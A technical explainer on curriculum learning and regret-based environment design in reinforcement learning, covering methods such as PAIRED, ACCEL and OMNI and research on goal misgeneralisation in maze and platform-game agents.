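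A coin-flip task should show no learning progress, but only if the success rates are estimated accurately. Two success rates that each come from 20 coin flips differ by about 0.13 on average, more than the real improvement of an agent whose success rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15. With 2,000 flips each, the average difference falls to about 0.013. Florensa and colleagues found that learning progress and the 0.1–0.9 rule led to very similar learning on their four-legged robot, but measuring progress took more attempts.

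Learning progress also helps against forgetting. Zhang and colleagues use the absolute difference between their averages, so a task gets more practice when the agent gets worse at it. Under the p(1 − p) rule, a task with a success rate of 0.99 gets only a twenty-fifth of the practice of a task at 0.5, so a decline can go undetected for a long time. Goal GAN takes a third of its goals from the store to guard against this. Aphale and Singh give each task instance its own reverse curriculum. They add a bonus to p(1 − p) that grows with the time since the instance was last practised, and they give every instance a minimum chance of selection.

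### Keeping practice pointed at the target

An agent can keep improving without getting closer to solving the task that matters. In *DISCOVER*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) saw this with a simulated arm that had to move a cube to a particular place. Always attempting the final goal worked better than some methods that chose goals for novelty or difficulty. They attribute this to the large space of possible cube positions, most of which were irrelevant to the target.

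*Self-paced* reinforcement learning deals with drift by starting with tasks that the agent can do and gradually shifting practice towards a target distribution μ. In SPDL, an algorithm that Klink and colleagues introduced in 2020, the distribution of practice tasks q maximises

expected return − α KL(q‖μ),

with a limit on how far q can move in one update. Without that limit, the solution is to practise each task c in proportion to μ(c)e^(V(c)/α), where V(c) is the agent's expected return on it. Suppose the target is 90% a hard task that the agent always fails and 10% an easy one that it always solves. With α = 0.2, the easy task gets 94% of the practice, and with α = 1 it gets 23%. Once the agent has mastered both, the practice matches the target exactly.

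*Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also favours tasks with middling success rates, but combines this preference with a measure of how closely each task relates to the target tasks the agent still needs to learn.

DISCOVER needs no target distribution or measure of similarity. It picks practice goals from the places g that the agent has already reached, and chooses the one that maximises

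α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)].

Here s₀ is the start, g* is the target, and V is roughly the negative of the number of steps the agent needs to get from one place to another. Several critics estimate V, and σ measures how much they disagree. The first bracket favours goals that are within reach but still uncertain, and the second favours goals that seem close to the target. The program raises α when the agent misses too many goals and lowers it when the agent reaches too many, to bring the success rate to about 50%.

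Suppose goal A is 20 steps from the start and 100 from the target, while goal B is 40 from the start and 60 from the target. Ignoring uncertainty, α = 0.9 gives A a score of −28 and B a score of −42, so the agent practises A, the easier goal. With α = 0.1, which is close to the average in the experiments, the scores are −92 and −58, so the agent practises B.

Directing exploration toward the target matters most when the space has many dimensions. With 10 distinguishable positions per dimension, a two-dimensional space has 100 combinations and a six-dimensional space has a million. In random mazes, methods that didn't direct exploration toward the target succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three, while DISCOVER succeeded in up to six. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also proved that, under strong assumptions about how well the critics generalise, the number of episodes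 needed grows with the distance to the target and doesn't depend on the size of the whole space. In practice, the critics have to estimate the direction of a target that the agent has never reached.

### Asking a language model what is worth learning

When the tasks are varied enough, some can be learnable but pointless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware in slightly new ways, where each arrangement is a new task with its own learning progress. Their solution, OMNI, uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting to learn next, given a list of what the agent can already do. It then multiplies the sampling weight of every "boring" task by 0.001.

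They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used its 15 original tasks that did not involve survival and added 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also tested it in BabyAI, a gridworld with 1,364 tasks written as instructions, and in a simulated kitchen where the language model invented the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

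| Setting | Random tasks | Learning progress | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, original tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because an agent that is good at finding wood can also find seven pieces of it. The kitchen comparison is less informative, since the other two methods used randomly assembled tasks that were mostly too hard.

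In Crafter, the language model's choices worked almost as well as a list the researchers had written themselves. But the researchers had also decided which tasks counted as interesting, so the result shows that the model can reproduce their judgement. That judgement may not suit every use of the agent.

That judgement largely determines which skills the agent learns. If all 105 learnable tasks in Crafter showed equal progress, 100,000 attempts would include about 6,600 at each interesting task and about seven at each boring one. The agent would learn a boring task only if practice on other tasks carried over to it. When the language model also invents the tasks, as in the kitchen, the agent never practises a task that the model doesn't suggest.

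Suppose a kitchen robot earns a reward of 1 for completing any task, and the language model labels checking that the hob is off as dull repetition. The robot will learn to slice potatoes but may never learn to check the hob. Both tasks earn the same reward, so the preference comes from the language model, which learned it from human writing that seldom mentions routine checks.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this approach to tasks that a language model writes as code. The model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly different. Zhang and colleagues warn that training a task generator to satisfy such a judge will eventually make the judge a poor guide to what is interesting. They suggest updating it with new human ratings.

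### Language models that write practice levels

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, combine a language model with the p(1 − p) rule. Their agent plays Craftax, a survival game in which it has to gather materials, make equipment and fight its way down through successive floors. The training loop works as follows:

1. Pick an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time, favouring levels with a high p(1 − p).
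2. Give the language model a description of that level and the agent's success rates, and ask it to describe a new one.
3. Have it write the code for the new level, and discard any code that fails to run.
4. Train the agent on new and old levels, with 20% of the practice always in the ordinary game.

Early levels came with tools and materials already in place, and later ones removed them. The agent's average return in the ordinary game was 48.55. The best alternative, the same agent without a curriculum, averaged 41.59. The agent trained with the curriculum defeated a gnome warrior in about 15% of games, while the other agents never did.

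Most of the gain came from letting the language model change the level itself. When it could only choose the goal, the return fell to 42.82. When it had no information about the agent's performance, the return fell to 41.12, no better than with no curriculum. Choosing the earlier levels at random instead of by the p(1 − p) rule reduced the return only slightly, to 46.44, but the success rate against the gnome warrior fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. The rule therefore seems to matter most for skills that depend on many earlier ones.

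The success rates were misleading at first. Craftax also rewards simple things such as eating, so the agent collected those rewards and ignored the goals of the new levels. The resulting low success rates made these levels look too hard to the language model. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for completing a level's goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return. They acknowledge that levels where success depends on luck can still take up too much practice, and suggest adding a measure of learning progress.

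### What the agent doesn't practise

Every selector leaves out some tasks, and these omissions can shape the agent's behaviour as much as the tasks it includes. The experiments tested for only one of the effects below, the failure of self-play. The others are plausible consequences of how each method works.

| Selector | What gets little or no practice | What the agent may import |
|---|---|---|
| Goal GAN | Anything that the goal doesn't specify | An arbitrary posture or speed, if goals are only positions |
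| Asymmetric self-play | Places away from the proposer's favourite spot | Skill in one direction only |
| Learning progress | Tasks that need long practice before the first success | A repertoire of skills that improve in small steps |
| Self-paced learning | Useful stepping stones that are rare in the target distribution | Habits from the easiest target tasks |
| DISCOVER | Places off the way to the target | Reliance on one route |
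| OMNI | Tasks that a language model finds boring | People's written preferences about what is worth doing |
| Dreaming in Code | Skills missing from the game's list of achievements | Tactics that suit easier versions of the game |

These gaps don't show up in the success rates that guide training, because those rates cover only tasks the selector chose. In OMNI's kitchen, even the final evaluation used only tasks that had come up in training. To find the gaps, a designer needs a list of tasks drawn up independently of the selector.

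## Generating training environments by regret

A success rate can show which tasks are worth practising, but it doesn't produce them. A simulator can produce many tasks if it has free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) call such a simulator an *underspecified environment*. Setting all of its free parameters gives one concrete environment, called a *level*. In *unsupervised environment design*, a program called the *teacher* generates or selects levels to suit the current ability of the agent in training, called the *student*.

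### What the teacher should look for

The table shows invented returns for three mazes and how often three kinds of teacher would choose each maze. *Regret* on a level is the best achievable return minus the student's return.

| Maze | Student's return | Best possible return | Regret | Random teacher | Lowest-return teacher | Highest-regret teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | One time in three | Always | Never |
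| Open room, already mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | One time in three | Never | Never |
| A few turns, half learned | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | One time in three | Never | Always |

The random teacher, which uses *domain randomisation*, uses two-thirds of the training on mazes from which the student learns nothing. The lowest-return teacher is meant to target the student's weaknesses, but it selects the impossible maze. Regret is zero on the impossible maze because no policy can do better there, and zero on the mastered one because the student already does as well as possible.

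High regret doesn't guarantee that the student can learn from a level. If the student always fails a long maze with a best return of 0.6, its regret is 0.6, which is higher than on the half-learned maze. Dennis and colleagues argue that regret at least favours the easier of two unsolved levels when faster solutions earn more. In their mazes, a success after a fraction f of the time limit earns 1 − 0.9f. If the student fails both, a maze that a good agent solves in a tenth of the time limit has a regret of 0.91, and one that takes half the limit has a regret of 0.55. With an undiscounted reward of 1 for any success, both would have a regret of 1, so regret wouldn't lead the teacher to start with the easier one.

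### Estimating regret with a second agent

The best possible return is usually unknown. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, uses a second agent to estimate it:

1. A level-building network places the student, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall in an empty grid.
2. The student and a second agent, the *antagonist*, each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
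4. It trains the level builder and the antagonist to increase this number and the student to reduce it, then goes back to step 1.

The builder gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Once the student can solve simple mazes, the builder has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues tested the students on an unseen, hand-made labyrinth. PAIRED's students solved it in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for students whose teacher minimised their return and 0% for students trained on random mazes. In a second hand-made maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

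The level builder also faces sparse rewards, since it makes dozens of choices before it gets any. Dennis and colleagues also tried a builder that went through all 169 cells of the grid one at a time. Agents trained with it solved mazes with paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for agents trained with the usual builder. The researchers suspect that its early, random mazes were mostly impossible, so the agents couldn't learn and the builder never received a useful reward.

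PAIRED also depends on the antagonist. If both agents fail a solvable level, its estimated regret is zero, just as for an impossible one. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe a different failure in a car-racing game. The builder found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the tracks became simpler over time, and the student learned a way of driving that worked badly even on simple tracks. The more successful runs used the same driving reward, so the choice of tracks caused the failure.

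### Replaying and editing levels

*Prioritised level replay* doesn't train a level builder. It generates levels at random and keeps the useful ones. Jiang and colleagues' robust version works as follows:

1. Before each episode, decide at random whether to generate a level or replay a stored one.
2. To generate, create a random level and let the student play it without learning from it. Estimate the regret, and store the level if it scores high enough.
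3. To replay, draw a stored level, favouring those with high estimated regret and those not used recently. Train the student on it and update the estimate.

The original version also trains the student in step 2. The robust version skips that training, so its student trains on only half of the experience if the program generates and replays equally often, yet the results improved. In the racing game, its students did better on copies of Formula One circuits after half as many updates. In the mazes, both versions did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion.

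Random generation rarely produces an intricate level. ACCEL, introduced by Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore builds on the levels it has already found. It adds these steps to robust replay:

1. After training on a stored level, make a few random changes, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal.
2. Let the student play the edited level without learning from it.
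3. Store the edited level if its estimated regret is high.

Repeated edits turn empty rooms into longer and more complicated mazes. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes the regret only slightly. A single wall can change it a lot by sealing off the goal, but the edited level then scores low and drops out.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested their students on mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than any they had trained on. Students trained with ACCEL solved 53% of these mazes and those trained with replay alone solved 25%, while those trained with the other methods failed. The successful ACCEL students roughly followed the wall on their left, whereas Jiang and colleagues' student, trained by replay, roughly followed the wall on its right. The reward favours neither side, and chance early in training could explain the difference. Following a wall works when all the walls are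 connected, but an agent that strictly followed one could circle a detached block forever.

A poor mix of levels can also teach an agent not to attempt the task. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with stumps, pits and stairs, where a fall costs 100 points. Most of the possible terrains were too hard to learn from. They suggest that agents trained with other methods did badly because an agent that mostly faces such terrain may learn to avoid falling and never try to walk forward. ACCEL's agents reached about 75% of the best possible score, almost three times the score of the next best method.

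### What the equilibrium guarantees

The theory treats training as a game between teacher and student. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues proved that the student then follows a *minimax regret* policy, which keeps its largest regret on any level as small as possible:

π ∈ argmin_π max_θ [ U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π) ].

Here θ is a level, U_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π on it, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level.

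A simplified version of one of their examples shows why minimax regret can be a better objective than average score. Suppose any score of 75 or more counts as a success. One policy scores 75 on all five levels, and another scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. The second has the higher average (80 versus 75) but fails a level that the first solves. If these are the only two policies, the first one's largest regret is 25 and the second's is 75, so the first, which always succeeds, is the minimax regret policy.

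A minimax regret policy is certain to solve every solvable level if a single policy can solve them all and successes are similar enough in value. If every failure earns 0, the least valuable success must be worth more than half of the most valuable one. A policy that solves every solvable level then always has less regret than it would from failing any one of them, so a policy that fails one can't be the minimax choice.

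An undiscounted reward of 1 for success meets the second condition. With γ = 0.99, the condition fails if some successes are almost immediate and others take 69 steps or more, because the late ones are worth less than half as much. The maze reward that Dennis and colleagues used also fails the condition, since the reward ranges from almost 1 down to 0.1. The theorem therefore can't explain their good results, although a student can still succeed when the condition isn't met.

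The equilibrium guarantee also depends on how the method chooses levels. In PAIRED, the builder and the antagonist have to find the best joint response to the student. In replay, the student must train only on high-regret levels, which is why the robust version doesn't learn from newly generated ones. Jiang and colleagues proved that if a fraction q of training is on random levels, the student's largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2qR, where R is the range of possible returns. For returns between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.2 when q is 10%. When q is 50%, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't be larger than 1 anyway.

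None of these results shows that training will reach an equilibrium. They also assume that the teacher knows the true regret.

### Estimating regret from the student's own predictions

Replay and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from V(s), the return that the student's critic predicts from state s. One common estimate is *positive value loss*. It starts from the critic's error at each step,

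δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and averages the positive part of the accumulated errors over an episode of length T:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 ).

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. The score is high when the student does better than the critic expected. The other common estimate, *maximum Monte Carlo* or MaxMC, compares the critic's predictions with the highest return that the student has ever achieved on the level:

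MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t [ R_max − V(s_t) ].

Both can be badly wrong when the critic's predictions are wrong. The table shows three solvable levels with a reward of 1, no discounting and λ = 1. For simplicity, the critic predicts the same value throughout each episode, and the last column is an average over many attempts.

| Level | Success rate | Critic's prediction | True regret | MaxMC | PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
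| Never solved | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half learned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mastered, but the critic is too pessimistic | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The level with the greatest regret gets the lowest score. Positive value loss even ranks the mastered level above the half-learned one, because every success on the mastered level yields a higher return than the critic predicted.

Rutherford and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. They scored 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC was unrelated to how learnable a level was, and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but was so noisy that mastered levels often scored as high as learnable ones. They suspect that the critic predicts badly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. When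 four robots shared a map, the regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels.

Their alternative chooses levels by the p(1 − p) rule instead of by regret. To test it, they ran each trained policy on 10,000 random solvable levels and looked at the small share on which it did worst. On the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success rates, but the policies trained on learnable levels did better on their worst levels.

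Rutherford and colleagues also tested a teacher that was given information about which levels were solvable and scored those levels by failure rate, which is close to true regret. It did as well as their own method. Without the solvability information, the same score did badly because it favoured impossible levels. This suggests that regret is a sound objective and that the problem is how it is estimated. Because of these findings, Mitsides and colleagues chose their levels by learnability.

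### Newer estimates

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add a second source of information. They train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and estimate regret as

PVL + α × (average prediction error).

The idea is that a level is probably still hard if the student's experience there is hard to predict. A level also gets credit if the estimated regret of the levels replayed in the next round falls after the student practises on it, which suggests that the practice carries over. This measure, called *co-learnability*, is rough because all levels practised in the same round get the same credit.

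TRACED otherwise follows ACCEL. After 10,000 updates, its students solved unseen mazes of 12 kinds in 70% of attempts. They solved 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. TRACED did better in 13.8 hours than ACCEL did in 26.6 hours. On the mazes of 51 by 51 cells, TRACED solved 27% and ACCEL solved 20%, but results varied too much between runs for this difference to be good evidence that TRACED is better. ACCEL's 20% is also far below the 53% that Parker-Holder and colleagues reported, possibly because Cho and colleagues ran fewer simulations in parallel.

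The prediction error needs careful weighting. When Cho and colleagues made its weight, α, a hundred times larger, the success rate fell to 7%. Prediction error could also draw the teacher to levels with random events, much as some exploration bonuses draw agents to a random display.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, look for disappointments, whereas positive value loss looks for pleasant surprises. For each stretch of n steps, their estimate compares the best prospect that the critic saw along the way with the prospect at the end:

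G_t^(n) = max_{0≤m≤n} W_m − W_n,

where W_m = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{m−1}r_{t+m−1} + γ^m V(s_{t+m}).

If a student approaches a door and then wanders off, the critic's predictions might go from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.2. With no rewards or discounting, the estimate for this stretch is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The full score, called *Maximised Negative Advantage*, averages over stretches of different lengths and over the episode. If the student has never solved the level, the score is zero, because an overoptimistic critic could otherwise give impossible levels high scores. This rule also excludes solvable levels the student hasn't solved yet, so the score can't help the student solve a level for the first time.

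Mead and colleagues tested the estimate on mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the student can reach the goal without the key, so the few that require it are easy to miss. Replay did extremely poorly with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one. Choosing levels by p(1 − p) also did poorly. Mead and colleagues think this is because that rule depends only on whether an attempt succeeded, not on what happened along the way.

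They also returned to training a level builder, but had it create each part of the maze only when the student first saw it. The builder can then receive a reward for each part, which eases its sparse-reward problem. This method did best on the key mazes, and its lead grew with the size of the training mazes. However, training took about four times as long as it did with replay or ACCEL.

### When the highest regret can't fall

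A teacher that knows the true regret can still get stuck. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this *regret stagnation* and illustrates it with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left or right turn. The student can't see which side the goal is on.

Suppose the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. Regret compares the student with a policy made for each layout, which would earn 1. A student that can't tell the layouts apart can do no better in the worst case than choose at random. This gives it an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 on both layouts, so training can't reduce its worst-case regret below 1.

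If the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns slightly less than 1 and failure earns 0, the student's regret in them stays below 1 even if it never solves one. So the teacher keeps choosing T-mazes, and the student never learns to solve the ordinary mazes. Its policy is still a minimax regret policy, since no other policy has a lower maximum regret. The guarantee that such a policy solves every solvable level doesn't apply, because no single policy can succeed in both T-mazes. Choosing levels by p(1 − p) wouldn't help either, because the student succeeds in each T-maze half the time, which gives the highest possible score.

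Beukman and colleagues' refinement fixes the student's behaviour in the situations that arise in the highest-regret levels, then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels, and repeats this until none are left. In the example, the student would keep choosing at random in T-mazes and go on to learn the ordinary mazes. Students trained with their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning in experiments where ordinary regret-based training stalled.

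Stagnation may also come from the student. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Kinetix, a large collection of physics puzzles. In the most complex puzzles, replay kept prioritizing levels that the student rarely solved. Meanwhile, the student's network weights grew, and its critic got worse at predicting which attempts would go well.

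They then limited the size of the weights and changed how the critic learns, but kept the rule for choosing levels. This improved results with replay, ACCEL, selection by learnability and even random levels. When they extended training on the simplest puzzles from 2 billion to 5 billion steps, the original student's return fell, while the modified student's kept improving. Designers whose curriculum has stalled should therefore check how the student learns before replacing the method that chooses levels.

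### Choosing the task along with the level

The methods so far vary the level but keep the task fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) extends regret-based design to pairs of tasks and levels. A maze without a key is fine for the task of reaching the goal but makes fetching a key impossible, so picking tasks and levels separately can produce many unsolvable pairs. The paper's method, ATLAS, chooses and edits the two together. It did far better than random pairing, especially when few random pairs were solvable.

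Researchers have also used regret estimates for environments written as programs. *SPADE* (2026) generates such environments and uses hints to estimate the regret on each one.

### What to monitor

The student's return on its training levels is hard to interpret, because the teacher keeps changing them. A falling return could mean that the levels are getting harder or that the student is getting worse. Four other measurements are more informative:

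- **The share of training levels that are solvable.** In a maze, a path-finding program can check this exactly. Elsewhere, the designer can count the levels that any agent has ever solved, which gives a lower limit.
- **The diversity of the levels.** Useful statistics for mazes include the number of walls and the length of the shortest solution. Their spread matters as well as their average, since a builder can make ever longer mazes that all look alike. Mead and colleagues blame a lack of variety for the poor results of a builder that designed the whole maze in advance.
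- **The success rate on the levels with the highest estimated regret.** If it stays near 1, the estimate is probably favouring mastered levels. If it stays near 0, the levels may be impossible or too hard, or the student may have stopped learning.
- **The return on held-out levels.** Hand-made levels test particular skills, and a large random sample shows where the student is weakest. Rutherford and colleagues picked out the worst levels in their sample and then ran the policy on them again, because some levels look bad only through bad luck. A few held-out levels should also differ in ways that the generator can't produce. If every generated maze has grey walls, for example, only a maze with walls of another colour can reveal whether the student depends on the grey.

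## How the training environments shape the goal an agent learns

An agent that has only seen grey walls may get lost among blue ones. More worryingly, it may cross the new level as skilfully as ever but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still clearing the obstacles.

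This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal the designer didn't intend. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But running right also led to the coin in every training level, so both goals earned the same reward. Running right is a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels but not elsewhere. Saying that an agent has such a goal means only that it behaves as though it did.

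Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simpler case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to go to that corner will do well in training but badly when the cheese is elsewhere. The paper examines whether a better choice of training levels can prevent this.

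### Levels that separate two goals

Let U_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π on level θ under the true goal, and Ũ_θ(π) its expected return under the proxy. A level is *non-separating* if every policy that maximises Ũ_θ also maximises U_θ. If the cheese is in the corner, every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese, so training on that level can't penalise a mouse for seeking the corner.

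A level is *C-separating* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C under the true goal:

U_θ(π) < max_π′ U_θ(π′) − C.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "distinguishing". Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels, all other levels are non-separating, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be the most the trained policy can fall short of the best possible value of its objective.

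The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

U_train(π) ≥ max_π′ U_train(π′) − ε and U_deploy(π) < max_π′ U_deploy(π′) − βC.

The second theorem is about minimax regret, the objective that regret-based teachers aim for. If a policy's largest regret on any level is within ε of the smallest achievable, then

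U_deploy(π) ≥ max_π′ U_deploy(π′) − ε,

whatever mixture of those levels it meets in deployment.

Suppose that 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are separating, with a tolerance of ε = 0.02 and C = 0.5. A corner-seeking mouse is optimal on the other 99% of training levels, so even if it earns nothing on the separating ones, its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it can lose more than 0.5 on 90% of the levels, or more than 0.45 on average. By comparison, a policy within 0.02 of minimax regret loses at most 0.02.

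The second result holds because the policy observes the whole level. A single policy can therefore be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.02 of zero has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, and hence on any mixture of levels.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of minimax regret, because the same tolerance is much harder to meet in the worst case than on average. An agent that fails completely on one level in a hundred can still have an average shortfall within 0.02, but not a worst-case shortfall that small. The first theorem also shows only that a corner-seeking policy is possible. A cheese-seeking policy is near-optimal in training too, and the theorem doesn't predict which one the agent will learn.

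More separating levels would also help ordinary training. If the mouse loses more than 0.5 on each of these levels and they make up at least 4% of training, its average loss exceeds 0.02 and it no longer counts as near-optimal.

### What happened in the gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small gridworlds. They trained agents with no separating levels, with only separating levels, and with shares ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested each agent on 256 separating levels. The last column shows roughly how many separating levels an agent trained on random levels needed to learn the intended goal.

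| Gridworld | Most training levels | Proxy goal | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests to open | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still scored well on ordinary levels, and on separating levels they scored well when judged by the proxy. They were still competent but had learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough, so the necessary share seems to depend a lot on the task.

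Regret-based teachers needed fewer separating levels because they found the rare ones and replayed them. In the cheese-in-the-corner gridworld, all of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of the levels were separating, and some did so with fewer. The best combination was ACCEL, which edits stored levels, and exact regret, which a program calculated by solving each maze. It was robust in all three gridworlds even when only one level in 100,000 was separating.

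A designer usually can't calculate regret exactly. The estimate used instead was the highest return the agent had ever earned on a level minus its current average, and it failed badly with the keys and chests. Ordinary levels have ten chests, while separating levels have ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return there by chance. The estimate therefore understated how much better the agent could have done on those levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than training on random levels. Its ability to edit levels seems to have made the result worse by giving a misleading estimate more influence over training.

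Every method failed when the share of separating levels was too low. Replay can't repeat a separating level that the generator never produced, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL sometimes prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the generator produced no separating levels.

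Choosing levels by success rate works well for teaching skills, but it could neglect the levels that correct an agent's goal. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse happens to reach the cheese in 5% of its attempts at a level that separates the cheese from the corner. The p(1 − p) rule gives that level a score of 0.0475, about a fifth of the 0.25 for a half-learned ordinary level. Its regret is 0.95, almost twice the ordinary level's 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this rule for goal misgeneralisation. Choosing the levels with the lowest return isn't a safe substitute, since they found that it can leave the proxy in place when some levels offer little return to any agent.

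*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a simplified gridworld version of the cheese task, regret fell in sudden steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Going to a fixed corner is simpler than finding cheese that could be anywhere, so an agent may learn to go to the corner first and replace that proxy only if enough levels penalise it.

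*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) estimated how the complexity of each part of an agent's network would change if training began more often from a particular state. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in 40% of the levels and in a random place in the rest. During the first two phases of learning, the network responded mainly to states in which the cheese was above or to the left of the mouse, as it is when it is in the corner. The other directions became important only later. Agents trained with the cheese always placed at random also came to favour some directions by chance, but changing the mixture of levels made agents more likely to favour particular directions.

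### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee covers only levels that the simulator can produce. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy in advance, but some level has to expose it. If all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, an agent that seeks yellow things behaves the same as one that seeks cheese, however the walls are arranged. Regret is zero for both, so even a perfect teacher can't find a level that distinguishes them.

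Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound is also looser when the agent can't see which level it is in, because it grows by the smallest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve. In the T-maze described earlier, where the agent can't see which side the goal is on, that regret is already 1, so the bound does little to rule out bad behaviour.

Perhaps the riskiest assumption is that the reward is correct on the separating levels. Suppose that in the 1% of levels where the dish and the cheese are far apart, a faulty check rewards the mouse for reaching the dish instead of the cheese. A mouse that goes for the cheese gets no reward there, so its measured regret is 1. Random training would expose it to the fault once in a hundred episodes, but a regret-based teacher would replay those levels until the mouse learned to go to the dish. The teacher amplifies whatever behaviour is rewarded in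 unusual situations, where designers have usually checked the reward least carefully. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest treating the goal as uncertain in rare levels.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Most of the methods in earlier sections change the training tasks as the agent improves, so the agent's final goal may also depend on the order of those tasks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage, usually with a different object. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which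 had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the difference between two scores to predict how often an agent would choose one object over the other. For example, if agents choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the other pairs, even though the agents had never had a choice between two objects in training.

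Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did. An agent trained to reach red crosses could have learned to seek crosses, red things or only red crosses, because all three goals would have earned the same reward. The bias towards shape seems to come from the kind of network, since earlier studies of image-recognition networks found something similar.

The agent also kept its goals from the first stage through the second, even when the new object shared no features with the old one. When the objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new object's other features. For instance, an agent that already goes to crosses can reach a black cross without learning anything about black. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

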